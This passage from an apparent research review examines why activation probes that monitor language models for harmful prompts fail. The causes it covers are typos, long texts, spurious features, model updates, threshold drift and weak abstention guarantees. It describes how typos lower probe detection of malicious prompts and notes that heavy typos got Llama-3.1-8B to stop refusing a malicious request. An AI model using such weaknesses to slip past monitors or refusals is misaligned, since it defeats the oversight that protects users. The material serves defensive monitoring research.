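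Probes also perform poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). David and colleagues found that even ordinary typing errors can be a problem. They made an average of 3.3 small changes per prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a linear probe at the end of the prompt caught 97.4% of the original malicious prompts but only 85.4% of the altered ones. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so most of the decline would have been missed by looking at AUROC alone.

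The typos usually left the user's intention unchanged, but they sharply changed the activations at the affected token. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a short fixed text after the prompt and placed the probe there, in a separate branch of the computation that doesn't affect the answer. This reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6.

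Heavy typos in a prompt can change how the target model responds. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B no longer refused a malicious request when every second word had a typo. A refusal predictor that ignored the typos would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

### Why probes fail on new data

Training pushes a probe to use any feature that separates the examples, even one unrelated to why the target model behaves as it does. If all the malicious prompts in a dataset are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, a probe can tell them apart by detecting commands. It will then wrongly flag harmless commands and miss malicious questions.

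Some of the probes for harmful requests that Tsatsos tested had apparently learned, in large part, how alarming a prompt sounds. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. On XSTest, they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On OR-Bench, their lead was still 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B.

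Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate correctness probes on several narrow datasets, such as birth years and Olympic medals. All of the probes did reasonably well on their own data, but their weight vectors were mostly nearly perpendicular to each other. This, too, suggests that the probes had not found one general signal of success, which should have given them similar weights on every dataset.

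Someone using a probe may not notice that it has failed, because it still produces a score for every prompt. A draft model's failure on unfamiliar text is easier to notice, because the target model rejects its wrong guesses and text generation slows down.

### When the target is updated

Tsatsos also tested whether probes still work after the target model is trained further. Tsatsos took the original probes from four Qwen and Llama base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model: an instruction-tuned chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

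The activations had changed considerably, with the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotating by 17 to 35 degrees. But a linear probe measures activations only along its own weight vector, so changes at right angles to that vector do not affect its score. Reinforcement learning changed the activations much less. In a preliminary test, activations after this training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's.

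A probe may need a new threshold even when its AUROC is stable. With the original threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

Predicting behaviour after an update is also harder than this test suggests. The labels in the test stayed the same, because a harmful request remains harmful whichever model receives it. If developers train a model to refuse fewer requests, a probe trained on the old model's refusals may keep predicting the old behaviour, even if the activations have hardly changed.

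### Broader training data and abstention

Researchers can reduce these losses by training on more varied data. In the work of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the probes that worked best on other datasets were those trained on trivia questions, which cover many topics. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Models trained on a broader mix of tasks did better on unseen classification datasets, though the broader mix also included other classification tasks.

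However, training on varied data helps only up to a point. David and colleagues trained their probes on 28 datasets and still measured a large drop in performance on the one they left out. Training on prompts with typos reduced the drop caused by typos from 12 percentage points to 3.7, but moving the probe reduced it more.

A predictor can also abstain when it is unsure. In Ashok and May's tests of this approach on new datasets, the combined system lost an average of 2.3 points of accuracy. There is some evidence that low scores mean the same thing on new data. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied the trivia probe to questions about birth years, it tended to give the lowest scores to questions the model answered with "I don't know".

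Having a probe abstain when its confidence is low works only if the probe is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A linear probe's confidence depends on how far an activation vector lies from the boundary between the two classes, not on how much the vector resembles the training data. An unfamiliar prompt can therefore get a very confident score.

A conformal guarantee doesn't solve this, because its proof requires the new prompts to be exchangeable with the validation prompts. If prompts from a new source tend to get lower scores, their true labels will pass the cut-off more or less often than guaranteed. Tsatsos set an ordinary threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Overfitting may explain part of the drop if Tsatsos set the threshold on the same 450 prompts used to train the probes.

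Even when the inputs don't change, a guarantee that covers all prompts together can hold while the predictor misses rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 prompts, always predicting "no" satisfies a 90% guarantee and misses every case. A separate guarantee for these cases would need validation examples of them, and collecting 100 from ordinary use would take about a million runs. A change in the inputs or the target would require new examples.
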